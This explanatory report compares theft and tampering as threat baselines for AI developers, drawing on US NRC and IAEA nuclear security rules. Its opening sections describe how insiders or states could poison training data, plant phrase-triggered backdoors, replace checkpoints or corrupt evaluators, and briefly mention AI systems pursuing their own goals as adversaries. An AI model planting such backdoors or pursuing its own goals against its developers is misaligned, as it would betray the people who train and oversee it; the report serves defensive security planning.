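# Theft and Tampering as Separate Threat Baselines for AI Developers

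## What a threat baseline is, and what a thief or a tamperer wants from an AI developer

A threat baseline is a written description of the adversary that a defender is required, or has chosen, to be able to defeat. Nuclear regulators call theirs a design basis threat, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar problem. Someone may copy a model without authorization, which is theft, or secretly change a model or the data, code and saved files that go into it, which this report calls tampering. A tamperer may not share any of a thief's goals.

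### Why write the adversary down first

Whether protection is strong enough depends on the attacker. A lock that keeps out a passer-by will not keep out a locksmith or a colleague who has the key. A defender who has not decided which attackers to plan for cannot tell whether the protection is too weak or a waste of money. The NRC follows intelligence on possible attackers to determine "how much physical protection is enough" (NRC, *Threat Assessment* page).

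The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises states on nuclear security, explains the reasoning more fully in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). A specific description of the threats lets an operator spend on those that matter to its site instead of on generic ones, and it gives inspectors a standard for judging the finished system. It also divides responsibility, so that the operator answers for adversaries up to a stated strength and the state answers mainly for stronger ones. This division would matter a good deal for AI, since no private company can promise to defeat everything a great power might try, and nobody knows where the company's duty stops unless the limit is written down.

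The description covers motivation, intent and capability. Motivation may be money, politics, ideology, a grievance or blackmail. Intent is what the adversary means to do, such as take material or damage a plant. Capability takes up most of the description. The IAEA's model form has blanks for the number of attackers and their funding, tactics, tools and technical skills. It also covers whether they can interfere with suppliers and whether any inside help is active or limited to passing on information. The description doesn't specify an attack, so the operator works out attack scenarios from it afterwards.

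Some of the agency's advice on filling in the form is also useful in other fields. An author should describe one believable adversary rather than combine the most extreme traits of several groups. The author should also ignore existing defences when judging who could carry out an attack. Otherwise the baseline omits an adversary because a fence stops him, and the operator later removes the fence because the baseline lists no such adversary.

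People working on AI security have begun to write similar descriptions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on the attacker tiers of the US research organization RAND, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker's numbers, skill, time and money can be described in a sentence, but the attacker's goal takes longer to describe because it depends on what a developer has that someone could take or change.

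### From collected text to a running model

Google's *SAIF risk map components* defines a model as a pairing of code and weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them and has suitable code and hardware can run the model. Most leading developers keep the details of how they produce their models private, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the training data, code and intermediate files along with the six language models of *K2-Horizon* (2026). Nobody needs to steal these materials, but a closed developer has much the same ones and keeps them private.

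Production starts with collecting text: web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by other models. Little of the text on the public web is worth stealing, though a private or machine-written collection may be. Public text can still be worth altering. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, includes the case of an attacker who needs no access to the company because they pollute a public source before the developer downloads it.

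Next the developer filters the collection. Software removes duplicates and errors, and staff decide how much of each kind of text to keep. According to the K2 Team, even open releases rarely disclose the pipelines that built their data, so a rival would learn something from a stolen copy of a pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity* that an attacker who has studied the filters from the inside can write poisoned text designed to pass through them. Stealing a filter can therefore be a first step toward tampering. Someone with permission to change files would not need to study the filter, because they could loosen it or edit the stored data directly.

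Pre-training uses most of the computing power. The training program works through the filtered text, predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A thief could take the training code and settings, which are a recipe for a comparable model. A tamperer could change that code or an outside software library it depends on, for example to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a certain phrase. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor. Google also warns of backdoors in the definition of the network's architecture, which can survive a complete retraining.

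During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point. The K2 Team published 380 of them for its six models. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints attract tamperers because each stage of training starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an adversary who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and then replaces the genuine file with its weights. Everything the developer later builds from the replacement inherits the poisoning.

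After pre-training, the K2 Team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage it calls mid-training. Post-training then improved the model at particular kinds of work. For its largest model, the team trained five separate experts, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning. Each expert attempted tasks, a verifier scored the outcomes, and training favoured the attempts that succeeded. The team then merged the experts' weights into one model in a few minutes and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

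At this stage, a thief can steal more weights, along with private demonstrations and practice environments, and a tamperer can alter many small things that steer behaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists practice environments, evaluations and AI-based evaluators among the parts that a rogue insider could corrupt. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that a merged checkpoint inherits from every checkpoint that went into it. A tamperer who changes one expert can therefore affect the final product, though the change might not survive the averaging. Most post-training data comes from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it. They also think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than text from the open internet, where companies expect trouble.

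Last, the developer loads the final weights onto servers that answer users' requests. The weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and those of the smallest take up 2.2 gigabytes. Google also considers a model's size no major obstacle to stealing it. The published training data is much larger, at 21.6 terabytes. Deployment puts the weights on more machines, which gives a thief more places to steal them from. A tamperer can target the serving software or the procedure that puts a new model into service.

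What a developer needs to guard therefore depends on whom it is guarding against. A thief mainly wants the weights, the later checkpoints and the know-how. A tamperer can start on the public web, outside any perimeter the developer controls, and can interfere at every step after that.

### What each of them gains

Security engineers sort harms to a system by the property the attacker breaks. Stealing model weights breaks confidentiality, which means keeping information secret. Planting a backdoor in a model breaks integrity, which means keeping information and systems unaltered. Flooding an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaks availability, which means keeping a system running when people need it. These examples come from Banerjee and Aarne, who argue that market incentives already protect availability fairly well, since outages lose a company revenue and customers.

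The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies some poisoning of training data as an attack on availability because it can deny users a reliable service. Banerjee and Aarne classify deliberate damage to a model's abilities under integrity. A developer does not need to resolve this difference as long as it names the act in its baseline, since secret damage of this kind is tampering under either heading.

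A thief wants a capable model without paying to develop it. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than models whose weights anyone can download, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards, and does not face the legal and commercial pressures that push the developer to keep them. A rival state may also gain time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. The thief can benefit even if the developer stops using the model, and discovering the theft does not bring the copy back.

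A tamperer has more reason than a thief to keep the attack secret afterward, because an altered model is useful to the attacker only while the developer and its customers keep using it. This is true of both model sabotage, which makes the model worse, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The change has to survive any remaining training, pass the developer's tests and then stay unnoticed, perhaps for months. If the developer finds the change in time and still has a clean checkpoint, it can retrain from that checkpoint, at some expense, and the attacker gains little. A tamperer may therefore accept a small or slow effect in exchange for secrecy.

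### The people in question

The adversaries here are people. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI systems that pursue their own goals, as do Thiergart and colleagues, but a baseline for those systems would raise separate difficulties.

Insiders are people with authorized access who misuse it, alone or to help an outsider. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes their advantage to access, authority and knowledge, which let them choose the weakest target and the best moment, or spread the act over a long period.

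State services have large budgets, know of unpublished software flaws, have the patience for long operations, and can recruit insiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attack a model's integrity, though a state caught doing so risks retaliation.

Criminals, meaning groups that want money, have an obvious use for stolen weights. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would try tampering, which is technically demanding and pays poorly compared with theft or ransomware.

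### One description or two

The question is whether theft and tampering can share one description of the adversary or whether each needs its own, with controls to match. There is a decent case for a single description. The same foreign intelligence service might want to do either, and many of the entries on the IAEA's form, such as headcount, money, tools and inside help, would be the same for both. The form also lists theft and sabotage on adjacent lines, above a shared list of traits.

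However, the relevant attackers depend on the goal. A baseline for theft has to include criminals who, if Banerjee and Aarne are right, hardly belong in one for tampering. It can leave out a stranger who poisons a public web page, since that person has no means of stealing anything. Nuclear practice gives some support to separate baselines. The IAEA allows but does not require states to write separate threat statements for theft and sabotage, and the NRC's rule names radiological sabotage and theft as distinct threats.

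Even if a full description of one adversary covers both theft and tampering, a developer may still need two sets of defences, because a system that detects very large files going out will not detect a small one coming in.

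## The US nuclear rule that names two threats

The NRC describes its two adversaries in adjacent paragraphs of section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). Paragraph (a)(1) covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear site or its material that could endanger people through radiation. Paragraph (a)(2) covers theft or diversion of "formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material". Anyone who wants a nuclear precedent for separate baselines will probably cite this rule. Before 2007, the public text showed differences between the two adversaries, but the NRC now uses almost the same words for both and does not publish the remaining differences.

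### Who must defend against what

Strategic special nuclear material is material that could be used in a bomb: plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in uranium-235. A site has a formula quantity if the grams of uranium-235 plus 2.5 times the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium total 5,000 or more. Five kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, as would two kilograms of plutonium. A formula quantity is also called a Category I quantity.

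Commercial power reactors have to defend only against radiological sabotage, while fuel facilities with Category I quantities of nuclear material also have to defend against theft. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current rule, explains that reactors need not plan for theft because spent fuel is bulky, hot and so radioactive that the NRC considers most of it "self-protecting".

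Duke Energy's plan to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel at its Catawba plant was an awkward case for the rule. This fuel combines plutonium oxide with depleted uranium oxide, and it contained enough plutonium to exceed the legal threshold for the theft threat. But each assembly was more than 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6 percent plutonium. A thief would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. The NRC's staff concluded that the fuel would not attract thieves and exempted Duke from several of the theft requirements. The Commission approved the decision in June 2005.

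The quantity of material doesn't always determine the required protection, either. Some research reactors had Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium in 2007, yet the NRC required them to defend against neither threat. Two commenters objected that the same material needs the same protection from thieves wherever it is. The NRC called the exemption a policy decision and replied that most research reactors have limited amounts, in forms that are hard to handle or disperse. This is a weak answer for the reactors that had larger amounts, although the NRC added that a switch to less enriched fuel was scheduled or intended at those still using highly enriched uranium.

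By the NRC's reasoning, a leading AI developer resembles a Category I fuel facility more than a power reactor. Model weights, unlike spent fuel, are easy to carry off and use, and they are also a target for tampering.

### The two texts before 2007

The NRC published section 73.1 in November 1979 and later amended it to include a vehicle bomb. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposal to rewrite the section after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows the text then in force beside the proposed replacement. The table below compares the two old descriptions with the wording the NRC adopted in 2007.

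| | Sabotage, before 2007 | Theft, before 2007 | Both, since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers from outside | "Several persons" | "A small group", able to operate as two or more teams | A force able to attack as one group, several groups, groups plus individuals, or separate individuals |
| Inside help for those attackers | May include one knowledgeable individual, active or passive | The same | Knowledgeable help, active or passive, with no number given |
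| Threat from insiders | One insider, in any position | One individual, in any position, or a conspiracy | "An internal threat" |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | None | Land or water vehicle, possibly alongside an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Much of the rule's old wording was already the same for both threats. It described thieves and saboteurs alike as well-trained, dedicated people with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. It is unclear whether a "small group" was meant to be larger than "several persons", and the NRC later dropped both phrases as too subjective.

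The two threats differed most in their insiders. For both, an operator had to plan for one disloyal employee. For theft, it also had to plan for several people working together, who might know the site in detail and have "small tools, substitute material, false documents" to help them. The sabotage threat was stronger in one way, because only it included a vehicle bomb.

The 2005 notice lists the conspiracy but gives no reason for applying it only to theft, so any explanation is an inference. Theft of nuclear material probably takes more people. An insider has to reach the material, get it past the guards and exit searches, and hide the shortage from whoever checks the stock. If different employees control access, search people leaving, and check the stock, a thief may need help from more than one of them. The NRC's list fits this reading because it includes substitute material and false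 documents, which would help thieves conceal a loss. A saboteur has nothing to carry out and no shortage to hide, and one employee with the right access might do serious damage during a single shift.

The NRC may also have considered the consequences of theft, since stolen plutonium could end up in a bomb that explodes far from the site. Relatively few facilities have enough material to need the theft baseline, so the NRC could require precautions against conspiracies there without imposing the cost on every reactor.

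Neither explanation is conclusive. Reactors have backup safety systems, and a saboteur might need a colleague to disable one of them. Congress later told the NRC to consider help from several employees in any attack, without limiting this to theft. The old text may reflect an assumption that theft is a group crime and sabotage is the work of one angry employee.

The reasoning about theft also doesn't apply well to AI. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortage to hide, and one insider with the right access could do it alone. But a tamperer leaves something behind that other employees might find. If the nuclear assumption rested on theft being hard to conceal, an AI developer might have more reason to expect a conspiracy in tampering than in theft.

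### How the NRC brought the texts together

After September 11 the NRC reviewed its security requirements, and on April 29, 2003 it ordered reactors and Category I fuel facilities to defend against a stronger adversary. It did not publish the details. Operators had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen employees more thoroughly. The orders applied only to existing licensees, so the NRC set out to put their general features into the regulation.

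While the NRC was doing so, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required it to revise the two threats and consider twelve factors. The factors included the events of September 11, large coordinated teams, help from several employees, suicide attacks, attacks by air or water, cyber threats, fires and the theft of nuclear material. The Act did not require the NRC to include all twelve in the rule, and the NRC left some out.

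The 2007 rule replaced the old phrases about group size with a list of ways the adversary might attack. The proposal had referred to "one or more teams", and several commenters complained that "or" could let an operator prepare for only one team. The NRC did not really accept this, but it changed the wording. Operators must now be able to defend against each kind of attack on the list, whether the attackers come in one group or several.

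This change strengthened the sabotage threat by adding something the theft text already contained. The NRC also extended the vehicle bomb from sabotage to theft, and added a waterborne bomb and a cyber attack to both threats.

Its treatment of insiders is harder to interpret. The most informative difference between the old descriptions was that one listed a lone employee and the other a conspiracy. Both terms are gone, and each paragraph now lists only "an internal threat". The NRC explained that it wanted flexibility in defining the threat without adding details useful to an attacker. Readers can't tell whether the new phrase means that reactors must now prepare for a conspiracy or that some sites need to prepare for only one disloyal employee.

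Two small differences remain in the current text of *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In the sabotage paragraph, vehicles may take attackers and their equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", where a plant keeps the equipment most important to safety. The theft paragraph lacks these words, presumably because a thief is looking for the material instead.

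The other difference is in the exemptions. Certain licensees, such as fuel reprocessing plants licensed in the same way as reactors, need not plan for vehicles that carry saboteurs, but the eCFR lists no matching exemption for vehicles that carry thieves. The reason may be that a thief has more use for a vehicle than a saboteur does, but the difference could equally be an accident of drafting.

The texts may have become so similar partly because of how the NRC sets its upper limit, though the NRC did not give this as a reason. According to the NRC, the rule describes the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. That limit depends much more on the guards, including the weapons they may legally carry, than on what the attackers want. If the same kind of guard force has to stop both thieves and saboteurs, the limit will be about the same for both.

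Critics suspected that the limit was really about money. The NRC denied this and pointed out that the law forbids it to weigh costs when deciding what level of protection is adequate. But it accepted that costs could influence its guidance on how to comply.

Attacks by aircraft fell outside the limit. In around 820 comments, people asked the NRC to consider shielding reactors from aircraft with steel beams and cables, or something similar. The NRC answered that active defence against aircraft needs military weapons, so the government must provide it, while operators should prepare to limit the damage. Several commenters also wanted a clear boundary between the threats the operator must defeat and those the government must. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that each side should be ready to support the other. The rule is therefore less helpful for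 dividing responsibility than one would expect from the IAEA's advice.

This is a serious gap for anyone adapting the rule to AI. In 2007 the NRC insisted that the rule was about an attacker's capabilities, regardless of nationality or sponsor. Yet the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to rewrite much of its security regulation, describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. Copying that focus could leave out foreign intelligence services, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely tamperers.

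### What the public cannot read

The NRC deliberately leaves the exact numbers out of the regulation. It puts the size of the attacking force, its weapons and ammunition, and the size of its bombs in separate adversary characteristics documents. According to the NRC, one covers sabotage and another covers theft, and neither is public.

The NRC splits its guidance on applying the rule in the same way. Regulatory Guide 5.69 covers sabotage, and the NRC protects that guide as Safeguards Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. Regulatory Guide 5.70 covers theft and is classified.

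In 2007 the NRC wrote that the legal requirements in the two paragraphs "are the same", but that the guides and adversary characteristics documents for theft and sabotage contain different instructions for complying. The differences are classified, so the public knows that the NRC still treats thieves and saboteurs differently, but not whether the difference is one extra attacker or a completely different kind of plot.

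The guide on theft has the higher level of secrecy, but that is poor evidence that the thief is the more formidable adversary. The NRC may have classified the guide because of the material it is meant to protect, or because it contains intelligence about particular groups.

The rule's history gives another reason for caution. The words "willing to kill or be killed" first appeared in the regulation in 2007, although the NRC had assumed that level of commitment since its first design basis threats. The NRC can also revise the non-public documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the regulation's scope.

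The NRC kept the number of attackers secret but explained how it arrived at it. Its analysts studied the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, as well as attacks on protected sites and terrorist training manuals. September 11 was difficult to count. One official report treated it as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated it as a single act by four teams. AI developers have far fewer known cases to study, especially of tampering, so any number in an AI baseline will depend more on judgement.

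Some commenters accused the NRC of making secret rules, since it could change important details without telling the public. The NRC replied that the published text contains every legal requirement and that nobody can enforce the guides. This is probably legally right, but in practice an operator would be unwise to ignore the NRC's description of the adversary, because the NRC approves each reactor's security plan and tests it with mock attacks.

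An AI company could copy this arrangement by publishing one general description of the threats and keeping the separate details about thieves and tamperers private. Attackers would learn less than from full publication, but outsiders would have to trust that the company had planned for both.

### Changes up to December 2026

Both descriptions were still in force, with their 2007 wording, in the eCFR text of July 16, 2026. The paragraph on scope now also refers to part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. That reference was probably added when part 53 took effect, which was on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

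The NRC's 2026 proposal could have larger effects. It follows a May 2025 executive order requiring the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators, and the NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The proposal keeps both threats. Category I licensees would still have to design their protection against theft and sabotage "as stated in § 73.1(a)", and reactors would still have to defend against sabotage.

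Comments were due by July 27, but ten days earlier the NRC released its *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, because gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. The security proposal apparently remained pending into early December.

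Most of the changes concern how operators defend themselves. Reactors would no longer need a minimum of ten armed responders, and each member of a shift would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an agency press release that the old regulations reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is simply to save reactor owners money and that plants would become more vulnerable to attacks.

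One change would make the secret details more important. The NRC would let a reactor operator look for "achievable target sets", groups of equipment or actions that the design basis adversary could defeat to cause a radioactive release above set dose limits. If the operator found none, even without counting on guards or emergency action by staff, it would be exempt from most of the physical security rule for reactors. That finding could depend on how many attackers the NRC assumes and what they carry, which the public cannot check.

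## International nuclear guidance: different targets and different time to respond

The public text of the NRC's rule now describes thieves and saboteurs in almost the same words. IAEA guidance explains more about how theft and sabotage differ. The differences are mostly in what the attacker targets and how long the act takes.

The central document is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known as NSS 13 or INFCIRC/225. Its earlier editions were the IAEA's primary publication on nuclear security for nearly thirty years, according to Sarah Case Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. NSS 13 is now part of a series of more than 40 publications, ranging from broad principles to technical instructions. They are not binding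 on states, but many states base their regulations on them.

NSS 13 covers theft and sabotage in separate chapters. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), the main guide to applying NSS 13, covers both in one design process. The operator still has to rank possible targets twice, once by how useful they would be to a thief and once by how much harm a saboteur could do with them.

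### Ranking material by its use to a thief

For theft, the IAEA ranks nuclear material by how hard it would be to make a bomb from it. The ranking depends mainly on the element, the enrichment, the quantity and whether the material has been in a reactor. The table shows the thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor. For uranium, the weights count only the uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
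|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

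Material in higher categories belongs further inside the site. Category III material needs an area with controlled access, and Category II material needs a protected area with a physical barrier around it. Category I material goes in a hardened room or enclosure in an inner area of the protected area.

An operator can't always lower the category by dividing the stock. The IAEA gives the example of two buildings that each hold 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Each stock alone would be Category II, but if a thief could take all 8 kilograms in one attack, the operator should treat the combined stock as Category I. Category I protection may be unnecessary if the buildings have separate defences and different groups of employees control them, because one insider could then reach only part of the material.

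Fuel that has been in a reactor can drop by one category if its radiation exceeds 1 gray (a unit of absorbed dose) per hour at one metre. At that rate, a person handling the fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects in less than an hour. The original assumption was that this would deter thieves. The IAEA now warns that some attackers have shown they are willing to die, and tells states to consider carefully whether to keep lowering the category. Stored fuel may also have to move back up a category as its radiation fades.

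This warning weakens part of the NRC's case for leaving theft out of the baseline for power reactors. The NRC relies partly on the radiation from spent fuel, yet its rule describes attackers as "willing to kill or be killed". The size of the fuel is a better reason, because a heavy fuel assembly is hard to move even for attackers who are willing to die.

### Ranking targets by the harm a saboteur could do

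The IAEA uses highly enriched fuel to show that a material's theft category is a poor guide to the danger from sabotage. Fresh fuel is a serious theft concern, but it gives off little radiation and releasing it would do little harm. After use in a reactor, the fuel is dangerous to carry and therefore harder to steal. But it also contains highly radioactive products that a saboteur could release, so it may be a more attractive target for sabotage.

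For sabotage, each state sets its own thresholds for "unacceptable" and "high" radiological consequences. It can define them by the amount of radioactive material released, the dose to a person at a certain place, or damage to the plant, such as significant core damage in a reactor. A fairly small release within the site could count as unacceptable, while high consequences would seriously affect people and the environment beyond the site boundary.

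If the possible harm is below the "unacceptable" threshold, the operator only has to secure safety equipment and control access to it. Between that threshold and the "high" threshold, the required protection increases with the possible harm. Above the "high" threshold, the operator has to identify "vital areas" and give them the strongest protection. These areas contain the material or equipment that a saboteur could use to cause a release that harmful.

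The IAEA offers a simple scale for states that don't want to calculate doses for every site. Reactors with a thermal power above 100 megawatts are in the top group, because sabotage there could cause severe health effects off the site. Reactors between 2 and 100 megawatts are in the middle group, where people nearby might need urgent protection. For smaller reactors, urgent protection would be needed only on the site.

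The most recent guidance on identifying targets is the IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets* (2024), which leaves theft targets to other publications. The operator first assumes that the sabotage succeeds, disregarding any protection from guards, barriers or emergency measures. If the radioactive material on the site still could not cause a release above the thresholds, the operator can end the analysis.

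The NRC's proposed search for "achievable target sets" also leaves out the protection guards provide, but its result depends on what the design basis adversary could defeat. The result of the IAEA's initial test depends only on what is on the site, so secret assumptions about the attacker's numbers or weapons cannot change it.

Sabotage targets include more than nuclear material. A saboteur could scatter material with explosives, or disable a cooling system so that the fuel's own heat causes damage. The IAEA therefore has operators consider the material, the equipment, and the actions staff must take to keep the plant safe. Identifying these targets takes an engineering study of the plant, whereas an operator can work out most theft categories from the stock records.

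The operator then has to choose which areas to designate as vital. Analysts model the combinations of failures that would lead to a release and look for a set of areas whose protection would prevent all of them. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can keep the fuel safe. A saboteur has to disable both, so the operator can prevent that attack by protecting one pump well enough. If the plant also had two stores of plutonium, each with a Category I quantity, the operator would have to protect both, because a thief needs only one.

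Saboteurs may also be able to act from a distance. The IAEA separates attacks by people on the site from attacks launched outside it, such as drone or missile strikes or the destruction of the heat sink that absorbs a plant's waste heat. Cyber attacks can belong to the second group. Guards and fences may do little against such attacks, so the plant has to rely more on its engineering, such as safety systems that keep working after damage.

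Someone has to move nuclear material to steal it, which limits what thieves can do from a distance. In its guide to threat statements, the IAEA says a cyber attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove the material. It could still help thieves by disabling alarms or interfering with the records of nuclear material. AI developers should not adopt this assumption, because an intruder can copy model weights over a network without anyone entering the building.

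The scope of the IAEA's sabotage guidance is also a poor fit for AI. The guidance covers sabotage that could release radiation and leaves states to decide whether to protect plants against economic damage, loss of power generation or harm to reputation. An AI baseline with a similar limit would cover tampering that endangers people but omit model sabotage that only wastes money or makes a product worse. AI developers also have no common measure of harm comparable to radiation dose, so agreeing on a threshold would be harder.

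### One form for both adversaries

The IAEA is less definite about whether theft and sabotage need separate descriptions of the adversary. Its guide to threat statements covers design basis threats and a simpler alternative, the representative threat statement. A regulator uses the simpler kind to write fixed security rules, which operators follow without necessarily seeing the threat information.

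The IAEA allows separate representative threat statements for theft and sabotage. These statements are less rigorous than design basis threats. It also allows different design basis threats, but its examples are for different facilities and activities, such as research reactors and the transport of spent fuel. The guide does not prevent a state from having separate design basis threats for theft and sabotage.

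The IAEA advises states to consider basing their requirements on "a design basis threat" for the most serious cases, which are theft of Category I material and sabotage with high radiological consequences. The singular "a" leaves it unclear whether one document should cover both cases or each should have its own.

The IAEA's model design basis threat is a single table with one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed adversaries. The author fills in the theft and sabotage rows with yes or no. If both are "yes" for the armed adversary, the rest of that column describes one group that might do either. The author can add footnotes on how much material the thieves take, whether they take it all at once, and how severe a release the saboteurs could cause.

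This is reasonable if the same people might attempt either act. But the form has no place to record, say, that a group would send eight people to steal plutonium but only three to damage a cooling system. A state that expects such a difference has to add it or fill in the form twice.

The IAEA's procedure for deciding which adversaries to include also suits sabotage better than theft. The IAEA lets authors leave out groups that cannot cause unacceptable radiological consequences, though it urges caution. It ranks sabotage targets by those same consequences, and it gives no equivalent test based on the theft categories. A careful author would presumably still include a group that could steal plutonium, but the procedure includes no method for judging that group.

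The IAEA's NSS 13 recommends a single protection system that works against both theft and sabotage and meets whichever requirements are stricter. Each target still gets the protection it needs. For example, if a room is both an inner area with Category I material and a vital area, the operator applies the measures for both.

The shared system makes sense because the same fence, cameras and guards can stop either kind of intruder. Some measures, though, are more useful against one than the other. Searching people as they leave may catch a thief, but it cannot undo the damage a saboteur has already done.

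### The race between the intruder and the guards

The IAEA compares two timelines to find out whether guards can interrupt an intruder before the attack is complete. The intruder's timeline ends when the attack is complete. The guards' timeline starts when a sensor or a person first notices something, continues while staff assess the alarm, and ends when the guards interrupt the intruder.

Delaying intruders helps the guards only after the first sign of an intrusion. A strong door may discourage intruders, but if no sensor covers it, even an hour spent cutting through it gives the guards no extra time.

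Guards usually have longer to stop a thief than a saboteur, because a saboteur's work ends at the target, while a thief has to collect the material and get it off the site. The extra time depends on the site, and might be very short if the thief has a light load and a short way out.

In a hypothetical example, a saboteur and a thief set off the same alarm on separate occasions, and each needs 240 seconds to reach the target. The saboteur needs another 60 seconds to damage it, so finishes 300 seconds after the alarm. The thief needs another 120 seconds to load the material and 180 to leave the site, so finishes after 540 seconds. The guards arrive 400 seconds after the alarm, when the saboteur has finished but the thief is still on the site.

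In this case the guards intercept the thief 40 seconds into the escape, with 140 seconds to spare, but they reach the saboteur 100 seconds too late. The operator could add barriers or station the guards closer to the target.

| Layout | Guards arrive | Saboteur finishes | Thief finishes | Whom the guards reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 s | 300 s | 540 s | Thief only |
| Extra 150-second barrier at the exit | 400 s | 300 s | 690 s | Thief only |
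| Extra 150-second barrier just before the target | 400 s | 450 s | 690 s | Both |
| Guards stationed closer | 280 s | 300 s | 540 s | Both |

The exit barrier delays the thief further, but the guards could already reach the thief in time and still cannot reach the saboteur. A barrier before the target would delay both, but an operator who tested the original site only against theft would have no reason to add it.

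Alarms can also fail, so the IAEA's method, called path analysis, estimates how likely the site is to detect an intruder while there is still time to respond. Suppose the alarm in the original layout has an 80 percent chance of detecting an intruder, and a second alarm, which intruders reach 120 seconds later, has a 90 percent chance. Whichever alarm detects the intruder first, the guards need 400 seconds from then to respond.

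Either alarm gives the guards enough time to catch the thief, because they would arrive at 520 seconds even if only the second one went off. If the alarms fail independently, the chance that both miss the thief is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, so the chance of detecting the thief in time is 98 percent. The alarms are just as likely to detect the saboteur, but the chance of doing so in time is zero because neither leaves the guards enough time to respond.

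If the 150-second barrier were added just before the target, the chance of detecting the saboteur in time would rise to 80 percent. Guards responding to the first alarm would then arrive in time, but guards responding to the second alarm would still be 70 seconds late.

The guards must arrive in time and also defeat the intruder. The IAEA recommends simulations and mock attacks to test the second, since a timeline cannot show who would win the fight.

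Guards can also use different strategies against thieves and saboteurs. They can try to block either intruder from reaching the target or stop the intruder before the task is complete. Against a thief, they can also use what the IAEA calls containment, letting the thief reach the material but preventing it from leaving the site. Containment does not help against a saboteur, who does not need to remove anything. For an AI developer, the value of containment would depend on how quickly a thief could move a copy of the weights out of the network.

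An attack that responders fail to stop in time does not always lead to the worst outcome. A plant's safety systems may prevent a radioactive release even after a saboteur has damaged some equipment, and staff may be able to restore what was disabled. After a theft, the operator can pursue the thief and the state can search for the material. NSS 13 includes recovering stolen material and limiting the effects of sabotage among the aims of physical protection, so a state has to plan for failing to prevent either theft or sabotage.

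### Insiders who take their time

A timeline works best when the attacker acts without a break, which an insider may not do. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an insider takes the material in one uninterrupted series of actions, from protracted theft, in which the insider takes small amounts over days or weeks. It leaves the full method for dealing with insiders to a separate guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*.

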